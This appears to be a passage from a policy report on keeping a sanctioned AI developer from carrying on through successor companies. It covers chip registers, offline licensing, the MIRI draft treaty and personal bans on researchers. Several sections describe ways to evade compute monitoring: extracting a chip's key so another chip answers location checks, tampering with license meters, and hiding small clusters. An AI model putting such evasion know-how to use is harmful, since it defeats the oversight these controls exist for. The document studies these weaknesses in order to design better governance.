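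People do try to cheat the IMO numbering system. In January 2026 German police turned away a tanker that called itself *Tavian* and gave a false IMO number. Its real number linked it to 11 names and seven flags since 2013, according to The Maritime Executive's *Germany Refused Baltic Passage to Sanctioned “Zombie” Tanker* (2026), and the United States had sanctioned it under one of those names. The trade journal Lloyd's List had reported the previous November that the false number, 1095337, had never belonged to any ship, according to Charter97's *У берегов Германии впервые прошел танкер-«зомби»* (2026), but the tanker still passed Germany's Baltic coast with Russian oil in early December.

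Whoever invented the number did it competently. IMO numbers contain a check against typing errors: multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results, and the last digit of the total should match the seventh digit. The false number passes:

(1 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (9 × 5) + (5 × 4) + (3 × 3) + (3 × 2) = 87

An official who checked only the form of the number would have accepted it. Exposing it took a search of the IMO's records.

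Even that search won't expose a real number taken from a scrapped ship unless the records show that the ship was scrapped. The shipping industry calls ships that use such numbers zombie vessels. Tahir (2026), in *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil*, described one that took the identity of the *Jamal*, a ship scrapped the year before, and apparently carried Iranian oil out through the Strait of Hormuz. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK later found that at least 17 ships with false identities had gone through 28 port inspections in three years, 20 of them in China and eight in Malaysia. Inspectors detained none of the ships. The Maritime Executive's *Zombie Tankers Are Avoiding Detection in Port State Inspections* (2026) reports NRK's suggestion that the ships carried expertly forged papers.

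Malaysia's maritime enforcement agency disputes one of these cases. NRK concluded that a tanker inspected at Malacca in June 2025 as the *Pepperoni* was really the *Tirex*, which is under American sanctions. The agency says they are two ships and that it located them 11 kilometers apart in July 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *否认对“僵尸油轮”监督不力，APMM指Tirex身处领海外* (2026). Even if the agency is right, the *Pepperoni* was using the number of a Norwegian tanker that shipbreakers in India took apart in 2022.

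Identifying a ship also does little if a government is willing to protect it. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) gives the IMO's count of ships with false flags as 587. Such ships are legally stateless, so foreign navies may board them. After European navies began doing so, many of the tankers that carry Russian oil moved to Russia's own register. *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) puts the number that moved at 107 since January 2025. Most of these ships were already under sanctions, so their identities were known, but navies could no longer board them as stateless. Developer A's government could do much the same by admitting that both data centers had been A's and letting them run anyway.

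### How nuclear inspectors cover a site

Nuclear inspectors also organize their work around places. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the government declares each facility's location, purpose, capacity and layout, and how nuclear material moves through it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the declared design. They measure the material, seal containers and install cameras, so they can detect missing material without knowing who owns the operating company. If the operator changes, the government reports the new name and address, and the inspections continue.

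The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They add that inspections can work even where a government's status is disputed. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but an agreement with the United States and the IAEA lets inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

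For AI, a government could declare each data center's address, its chips, the network that connects them and its power supply. A site with 10,000 chips of the kind common in 2024 would need very roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. If it drew 30 megawatts, inspectors would have a good reason to look for undeclared chips.

The declaration has to come early. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran argued that under an older rule, which it had gone back to in 2007, it had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build. An AI regime would need the stricter rule, because installing chips in a finished building may take only weeks.

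### A register of chips

An operator that loses its site license could move the chips to another building, so the regime would need to track chips as well as sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests doing this in stages. It starts with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a registry to record them, then adds random audits and records of who has held each chip, and finally adds security features inside the chips.

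A register would also help detect training runs spread over several sites, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier to carry out. If Developer A's successor used 4,000 chips in each of five buildings, each building might escape notice, but a register that recorded users as well as owners would show that one user had 20,000 chips.

Inspectors can check a register by visiting, counting chips and leaving cameras behind. They could also check remotely, by having servers at known places send messages that the chip must answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server:

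300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Using several servers can narrow the estimate. It is usually much looser than the physical limit, because real signals take indirect routes and are delayed by congestion.

The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. Impersonating the chip would require extracting that key, which is harder than painting another ship's number on a hull. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who extracted the key could load it onto a second chip elsewhere. The second chip would then answer for the first, and the register would show the wrong location.

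### Chips that stop without a new license

A register records where a chip is, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger mechanism called offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only if it has a valid digital license. The digital license is a small file, separate from the legal license, that permits a set amount of computing.

The license provider signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that the owner can't change. The file names one chip, so it won't work on another, and it has a number that goes up with each new license, so the owner can't reuse an old one. A meter on the chip counts the work done, for example in clock cycles. When the chip reaches its limit, it slows down or stops until it receives a new license.

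Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but research on using such licenses to govern AI is at an early stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a related design that places a second processor beside each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The second processor might need new firmware every three months, and it would block the AI chip from operating if it did not receive the update.

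To enforce a revocation, the authority would only have to refuse the next renewal. It would not have to enter the building or learn who had bought it. But the chips would continue until the current license ran out, and A could do a lot of work in that time. Suppose that A's chips are Nvidia H100s, which can each do about 989 trillion operations a second, and that they run at 40 percent of that speed:

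20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

| Time left on the licenses | Operations A could still perform |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

With 90 days left, A could do more than half of a training run at California's 10²⁶ threshold after losing its license. Weekly renewals would nearly remove the problem, but every honest data center would then need the authority's signature on time each week.

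If the license limited only the number of operations, A could also leave chips idle and save their remaining allowance for later. The license would therefore also need an expiry date, and the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

Who signs the licenses matters more than these details. If A's government signs, it can renew the licenses for company D on the day A loses them. If the chipmaker or the United States signs, other countries will worry that Washington could switch off their data centers during a trade dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design that would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. Suppose seven states share the signing power and any five can issue a license. A's government could not renew A's licenses even with three allies. But any three states could block a renewal, including one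 for a developer that had broken no rules. O'Gara and colleagues leave the design of shared licensing to further research.

The owner also has physical possession of the chip, and in A's case may have access to a government's laboratories. An attacker could try to falsify the meter or disable the part that slows the chip down. The sealed enclosure is supposed to detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. This would probably deter a company that feared discovery, but a state that had openly decided to continue A's work could sacrifice a few hundred chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

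### What existed by December 2026

American lawmakers were closer to requiring chips to report their location than to requiring permission to run them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that it would also make chipmakers share credible information about diverted chips. The act had not yet become law, but congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

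The Chip Security Act would apply to advanced chips sent abroad. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The department could therefore choose inspections over a technical check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement and lists "periodic" audits as one way to meet it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that audits on a predictable schedule give an owner time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrive.

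The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Soon afterwards Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for American audits. That supports Foster's account, at least for customers who leave the software running.

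None of this would let an authority refuse a renewal. A tracker could show that 10,000 chips were still in A's old building, but not that company D was now training a model on them. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure mechanisms for governing chips remotely. They estimated that ideal versions would take another two to five years to develop, assuming an opponent that wanted to avoid being caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

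### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft treaty relies mainly on inspectors on site because they don't think current chips are secure enough to monitor remotely.

The draft treaty is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, so it is much stricter than a licensing regime. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's frontier threshold, no matter who conducts it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developer A could not have held a frontier license under the treaty, but a licensing regime could use its rules on sites and chips.

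Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the state had declared and opened to monitoring. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations and chips, with serial numbers where available. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move the chips to a larger data center and use them remotely.

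The limit of 16 comes from how long an illegal training run would take. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their maximum speed, which gives 16 of them about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold easily, but would take two years to reach the banned level.

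Two of the rules would hinder a successor. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, so A could not lawfully empty its data centers between the start of an investigation and the revocation. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. If shipping had a similar rule, and every port enforced it, a scrapped tanker's number would be much harder to reuse.

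Either the American or the Chinese inspectors can withhold approval for a training run, so if A were based in one of those countries, its government could not approve a successor's run by itself. The governing council, however, would begin with the same two countries as members and approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection at home.

### Developer A asks for time at a third data center

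Suppose the authority revokes the licenses of A's two data centers. The state fund buys both buildings for company D, but D can't lawfully train anything there. Renaming A doesn't help either, and the authority doesn't have to argue about shareholders or control.

Company E, with 400 of A's engineers, then asks to rent 10,000 chips at a third data center. The site has a valid license and belongs to a cloud company with a good record. If the license binds only the site, E can start work immediately. Licenses on individual chips would not prevent this, because the third site's chips have valid licenses too.

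The license must therefore cover who uses the site. It could require the operator to identify every customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing power, and to get approval for each frontier training run. The authority would still need the continuity tests to decide whether E was A's successor, but it would apply them before E got any computing power, and only at data centers large enough for frontier work. As in the MIRI draft, it could ask to see E's training code and data first, and compare them with A's.

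| What A's backers do | License binds the site | License binds each chip | License binds the site and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell A's data centers to company D | Still revoked | Still revoked | Still revoked |
| Move A's chips to another licensed site | Allowed | Still revoked | Needs approval |
| Rent other chips at a licensed site | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Train at an undeclared site | Unlawful, if anyone finds it | Chips stop if they need renewals | Unlawful, if anyone finds it |

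The third column is a reason to use chip licenses as well, because only they could stop work at a site that nobody has found.

Fairness to the owner of A's data centers supports the same conclusion. If A was only a tenant, its landlord may have had nothing to do with the violation. Going by the draft treaty's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, A's 20,000 chips would have cost about $625 million, and an authority would face heavy pressure not to leave them idle for years. It could let the landlord take a new tenant, but it would then have to make sure the tenant wasn't company D. In practice, revoking a site's license would probably mean that nobody could do frontier work there until the authority had approved the next user.

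### Where the license would not reach

A site license covers only sites that someone has declared or discovered. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s, the size of each of A's data centers. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The search would be harder if a government were hiding the site in its own territory, because it could also withhold sales records and electricity data.

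Digital licenses work only on chips that have the mechanism. Manufacturers are producing large numbers of chips without it, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that each year of delay adds more. Scher and colleagues think that fitting a mechanism to existing chips might take one to two years if the authority already knew where the chips were. A country that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out. The MIRI draft would place inspectors in chip factories and stop production wherever monitoring was impossible, but a government would first have to accept those terms.

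Company E could also rent computing power in a country outside the regime. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to address this for Chinese companies by controlling the chips that foreign data centers receive. An authority that licensed only sites in member states would have no similar control over data centers elsewhere.

Even a complete register would gradually miss more as AI development came to need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 2 chips could do what had taken 16, and a 16-chip limit would miss clusters as capable as those it once covered. This is one reason their draft also restricts research, which a license for data centers and chips does not cover.

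Copied weights are harder still, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. At the speed calculated earlier, A's 20,000 chips would need almost five months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of a few dozen H100s, at 80 gigabytes each:

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips

A defense ministry might need only a few copies of a model, which would take far fewer chips than serving millions of customers. Twenty-five chips would just exceed the MIRI draft's limit, and a smaller model could run on few enough chips to stay under it. The draft focuses on training, and according to its commentary, controlling the use of finished models would require more invasive measures.

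Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips encrypt the weights before sending them out, so that only specific approved chips could read them. Either measure would tie A's model to hardware that the authority could refuse to license. But the measure would have to be in place before A trained the model, because an unencrypted copy made before it took effect would run on any suitable chips.

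## Licenses that bind researchers and managers

A successor with a copy of Developer A's weights and a few dozen chips can run A's old model. Training a better one takes people who remember which experiments failed and what to do when a training run goes wrong, and engineers write down only part of that. A team can take this knowledge to a new employer without a sale of shares, as Inflection's staff did when they joined Microsoft. A regime could therefore attach some duties to the people themselves, so that a revocation would still apply to them at each new company.

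### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

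Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had somewhere to put them almost immediately. GeekWire went through more than 200 court documents and found that by Saturday evening, some 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft had the papers ready for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. It was waiting only for the company registry in Washington state to open on Monday. It put the cost of taking on the team, including the shares that employees would otherwise lose, at about $25 billion:

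$25 billion ÷ 770 ≈ $32 million per employee

Microsoft never had to pay, because Altman returned to OpenAI after five days.

The letter shows that nearly everyone at a laboratory can agree over one weekend to leave. It is weaker evidence that they would have gone, because they signed to get Altman back, and a threat is easier to make than to carry out. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. But other companies were recruiting the same people, and the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match their pay, so some of the team would probably have gone elsewhere.

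The episode also does not show how long it would have taken to rebuild OpenAI. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had wanted to secure access to the intellectual property the partnership produced. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) quotes his boast from 2023: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." A startup with none of these would have needed much longer. A government that held A's data centers and a copy of its weights would be closer to Microsoft's position.

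The staff were also following particular people. If a regulator had barred Altman and Brockman from frontier work anywhere, Microsoft would have had less to offer the other 700 employees. A ban on a few leaders might therefore help break up a team, although a government could put someone else in charge and pay the staff well.

### What a personal rule could require

The narrowest rule is a ban on named managers. British financial regulators can prohibit a person they judge unfit from doing regulated work at any firm. An AI authority could do the same to a chief executive who hid dangerous results from inspectors, and the ban would apply at any other AI developer, including a successor company.

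A professional license would cover senior researchers too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both nuclear plants and the people who operate reactor controls, and an operator's license is valid only for a particular facility. An AI authority could require a personal license for anyone who leads a frontier training run or can copy the weights, which might be 60 of A's 1,500 staff. Data centers would then check the team's licenses before starting a run.

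No country is known to license AI researchers in this way, and it would be hard to decide what to test them on. A reactor operator can study a fixed design for an exam, but frontier AI has no agreed syllabus. The license might have to depend mainly on a researcher's record with inspectors. It would also need a shared register. American doctors who lost their license in one state used to start again in another, where the licensing board was unaware of the loss. In 1990 the federal government opened a data bank so that hospitals and licensing boards could check doctors' records.

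The broadest rule would bar A's former staff from working for its successor, perhaps for two years. An engineer can't tell from a job advertisement whether company E is a successor, and the authority may need months to decide. The rule would be fair only if it took effect when the authority published its finding, and if it gave employees time, say 60 days, to find another job.

### Company names and director numbers

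British company law restricts individual directors to prevent a related trick, in which they let a company fail and carry on its business through a new one. Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 applies to anyone who was a director in the 12 months before a company went into insolvent liquidation. For five years, that person may not direct, manage or help to found a company with the same name or one similar enough to suggest a connection. The Gazette's *Reusing a company name after liquidation* explains that the ban covers names the old company traded under as well as its registered name. Offenders can go to prison, and section 217 makes them personally liable for debts of the new company.

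According to *Phoenix Companies*, by the law firm Olliers, directors can still use the name if they buy the business from the liquidator and notify the creditors, or if a court agrees. A company that was already trading under the name throughout the previous year is also exempt. A government adapting the rule for AI would want to leave out that last exception, since a developer could set up a small company under the name in advance.

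The main weakness of section 216 is that it restricts only the name, so a director can open the same business under an unrelated name the following week. Companies D and E already have new names, so the rule would not apply to them. Personal liability would be more useful to an AI authority. If D's managers had to pay the company's fines themselves, they could not avoid the fines by leaving it without assets.

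A rule that binds individuals also requires officials to know who they are. Australia's company register used to accept directors' details without checking them, and the names on it included Mickey Mouse and Porky Pig, according to *Director identification numbers* (2022) by the registry software company Foster Moore. Directors must now prove their identity and obtain a 15-digit number, which they keep for life. The maximum civil penalty for failing to do so is A$1.1 million, according to iTnews' *Australian company directors now required to create digital ID*. The number doesn't stop anyone from directing a company, but it lets officials see that the same person ran several companies that failed.

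Registration took time. ASBFEO (2022), the small business ombudsman, reported that 1.3 million of Australia's 2.5 million directors had an identification number by November 2022, about 19 months after the scheme began. National Law Review's *Australian Business Registry Services Engages with Directors to Apply for Identification Numbers* (2024) reported that the registry was still contacting directors without one in February 2024.

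An AI authority would have far fewer people to register, perhaps a few thousand worldwide, but a list of directors would miss many of the people who matter. Company A's chief scientist could run company E's research without joining its board, while someone with a clean record signed the documents. Researchers would have to hold the number themselves, and their governments would have to vouch for them honestly.

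### The American rule on chip engineers

In October 2022 the United States began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and anyone living in the United States to get a license before supporting the development or production of chips at certain advanced Chinese factories. Fortune (2022) described the rule as the first time export controls on China had extended to people, and cited a report that it could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Some had become American citizens while working in Silicon Valley and later returned to China. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* noted that clerical and administrative work remained legal.

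Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people left. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, which Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls* repeated, but that figure counts people exposed to the rule, whether or not they left. In Semiconductor Digest, the consultancy IDTechEx wrote of "mass withdrawals" within days, without giving a total.

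The memory chip maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and several had already gone, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. Its chief executive, who had a US passport, had stepped down just before the announcement. Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop working on development. Foreign suppliers also withdrew American staff from Chinese customers, so factories lost some of the engineers who kept their machines running.

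AMEC, another equipment maker, is the best documented case. Zhang reported that two directors with US passports left its board some months after the rule, citing "personal reasons." AMEC's core technical team also fell from nine people to seven when two executives resigned to comply. The company said the departures would not hurt its ability to innovate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. AMEC had an interest in saying so, but its revenue did grow from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to about 9.1 billion in 2024.

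That growth doesn't measure what the lost engineers would have contributed. Chinese factories were replacing foreign equipment at the time, which brought AMEC orders whether or not its best products were late. YMTC struggled more at first and laid off staff in early 2023, but by 2025 its memory chips were again close to those of the leading foreign companies. The United States had also restricted equipment sales, so the effects of losing people and losing machines can't be separated. RSIS (2022), a research school in Singapore, warned in November 2022 that the loss of American talent might be irreversible. The recoveries at AMEC and YMTC suggest this was too pessimistic, at least for the strongest firms.

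AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, avoided having to choose between keeping his job and obeying the law by changing his nationality. He had spent 20 years in Silicon Valley and was an American citizen when the rule took effect. AMEC's April 2025 annual report disclosed that he had given up his US citizenship and regained Chinese nationality, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The company gave no reason, and Yin may have had several. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that he planned to sell a 0.046 percent stake in AMEC to pay the resulting taxes.

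The American rule had an immediate effect because it applied to people who valued their US passports and because companies took the risk of prosecution seriously. An international authority has no citizens and no passports to withhold.

### Banning Developer A's staff

Suppose the authority bans A's five top managers, suspends the licenses of its 60 senior researchers and forbids the other 1,435 employees to work for a successor. If A's home government enforces this, company D will struggle to find anyone who can train the model. If the government wants D to succeed, it can refuse both to prosecute its citizens and to extradite them. Many countries never extradite their own nationals. The government can also transfer the staff to a military institute by decree, so that they would have to disobey a government order to comply with the authority.

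Sanctions on Iranian scientists show how little a foreign ban can do when a researcher's job does not depend on foreign banks or conferences. In March 2007 the UN Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's AMAD Plan, on a sanctions list. Member states had to freeze his assets and watch his travel, but he still went on to lead SPND.

The table compares a government that enforces the ban with one that shelters A's staff while other countries enforce it.

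| Person | A's government enforces the ban | A's government shelters them |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with no plans to leave the country | Has to stop | Can continue |
| Researcher who hopes to work abroad later | Has to stop | Can continue, but may lose the chance |
| Foreign employee whose own government enforces the ban | Has to stop | Has to leave A's successor or change nationality |
| Researcher working under a false name | Has to stop, if anyone finds out | Can continue |

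The ban would work best on foreign employees. A has 300 of them, a fifth of its staff, and if they are spread evenly, 12 of its 60 senior researchers are foreign. Losing those 12 would slow the successor but probably not stop it, since AMEC kept going after its core technical team lost a similar share.

Other countries have some influence over a researcher who hopes to work abroad, but the home government can remove that influence by restricting travel. China has recently moved in this direction, though apparently for different reasons. In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for trips abroad. According to The Straits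 Times' version of the story, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could be on the list.

By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says this was not an outright ban and that it was unclear how many families were affected. New rules on exit bans, which cover threats to industrial and technological security among other cases, took effect on 15 September. The details of the travel curbs are uncertain because Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions.

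China's reported aim in restricting AI experts' travel was to keep technology and staff from going to the United States, especially after Meta tried to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while investigating the deal. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that researchers who return to China might now be making "one way journeys" (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*).

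If A's government adopted similar controls, a threat to deny its researchers foreign visas would have little effect, since they could not use the visas anyway. The controls would also prevent an engineer who objected to continuing A's work from quitting to take a job in another country. An engineer who wanted to tell inspectors about the work would have to consider whether the government would ever let their family leave.

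Personal bans therefore seem most useful against commercial successors and in countries that broadly accept the regime. A manager who moves company E to Singapore needs Singapore's permission to work there, and a member state could refuse it. Bans are much less effective against a state-backed project in the manager's home country.

### Penalties for people who did nothing wrong

Section 216 applies even to directors who did nothing dishonest, according to the British government's guidance *Re-use of company names*. That is tolerable because a director can keep working under a different company name. A ban on frontier AI work would be much harsher. A junior engineer who cleaned A's training data and knew nothing of its violations could lose two years of work in a field that changes every few months.

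Licenses that bind individuals also face legal objections. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which most countries have joined, protects a person's right to earn a living by freely chosen work. States can limit that right, but they need a good reason for each group they restrict. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A new law could override that policy in the interest of AI safety, but legislators would have to defend it to the researchers it would restrict.

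Paying people to stay away would be fairer. If A's 60 senior researchers each received $1 million a year for two years, the cost would be:

60 × $1 million × 2 = $120 million

An authority could perhaps raise this money from license fees, but it could not outbid a company like Microsoft, which was prepared to spend about $32 million per person on OpenAI's staff.

A broad ban could also strengthen the successor. If honest laboratories may not hire A's engineers, company D becomes the only employer that wants them. The duty should therefore restrict only work for a successor and leave people free to join any other licensed developer, because D has to replace every engineer who goes to a well-run competitor.

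The most serious objection is that binding individuals would discourage them from reporting violations. If revocation ends the career of everyone at A, an engineer who discovers hidden test results must either stay silent or end their own career and those of their colleagues. Inspectors would lose their best source on secret work, insiders like the defector who exposed Biopreparat.

Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. An AI authority could exempt employees from bans if they report a violation before it opens an investigation, and give shorter bans to those who cooperate afterwards. This would encourage people to report early, because a colleague might otherwise report first. It would do less for an engineer in a country that punishes contact with inspectors.

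These objections seem strong enough to rule out long bans for ordinary staff. A reasonable rule would ban managers and researchers only after a hearing finds that they took part in the violation or knowingly helped a successor. Other senior researchers might have their licenses suspended for a few weeks, on full pay, while investigators interview them.

### When AI does more of the research

Personal bans assume that a developer depends on a limited number of people. In 2026 the leading laboratories reported that AI was taking over part of their work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said that month it had an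 automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

Both companies measured themselves and benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. The figures are easy to overinterpret, because a model can write most of the code while people decide what to build. People also still supervised the work that Claude led. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

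For an illustration, suppose that training A's next model would take 200 people without AI help, and that AI does 26 percent of the work without needing any of their time:

200 × (1 − 0.26) = 148 people

If the share rose to 80 percent, 40 people would be enough. A government could more easily hide a team that small or recruit it from people who had never worked for A.

Bans on individuals might matter more for a while as teams shrink. If a staff of 200 shrinks to 40 people who choose the experiments and judge the results, losing ten of them would hurt the developer more than losing ten of the original 200. Senior researchers would then be the right people to license, provided they remained hard to replace.

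A's own model makes this less likely. If the model can do much of the research, a copy of its weights gives the successor some of the skill that would otherwise have left with the staff. A personal ban would not apply to the model, so A's government could have 40 loyal researchers from other laboratories work with the copy, and none of them would be on the authority's list. The authority could forbid anyone to use a revoked model for research and check a new developer's training logs for signs of such use.
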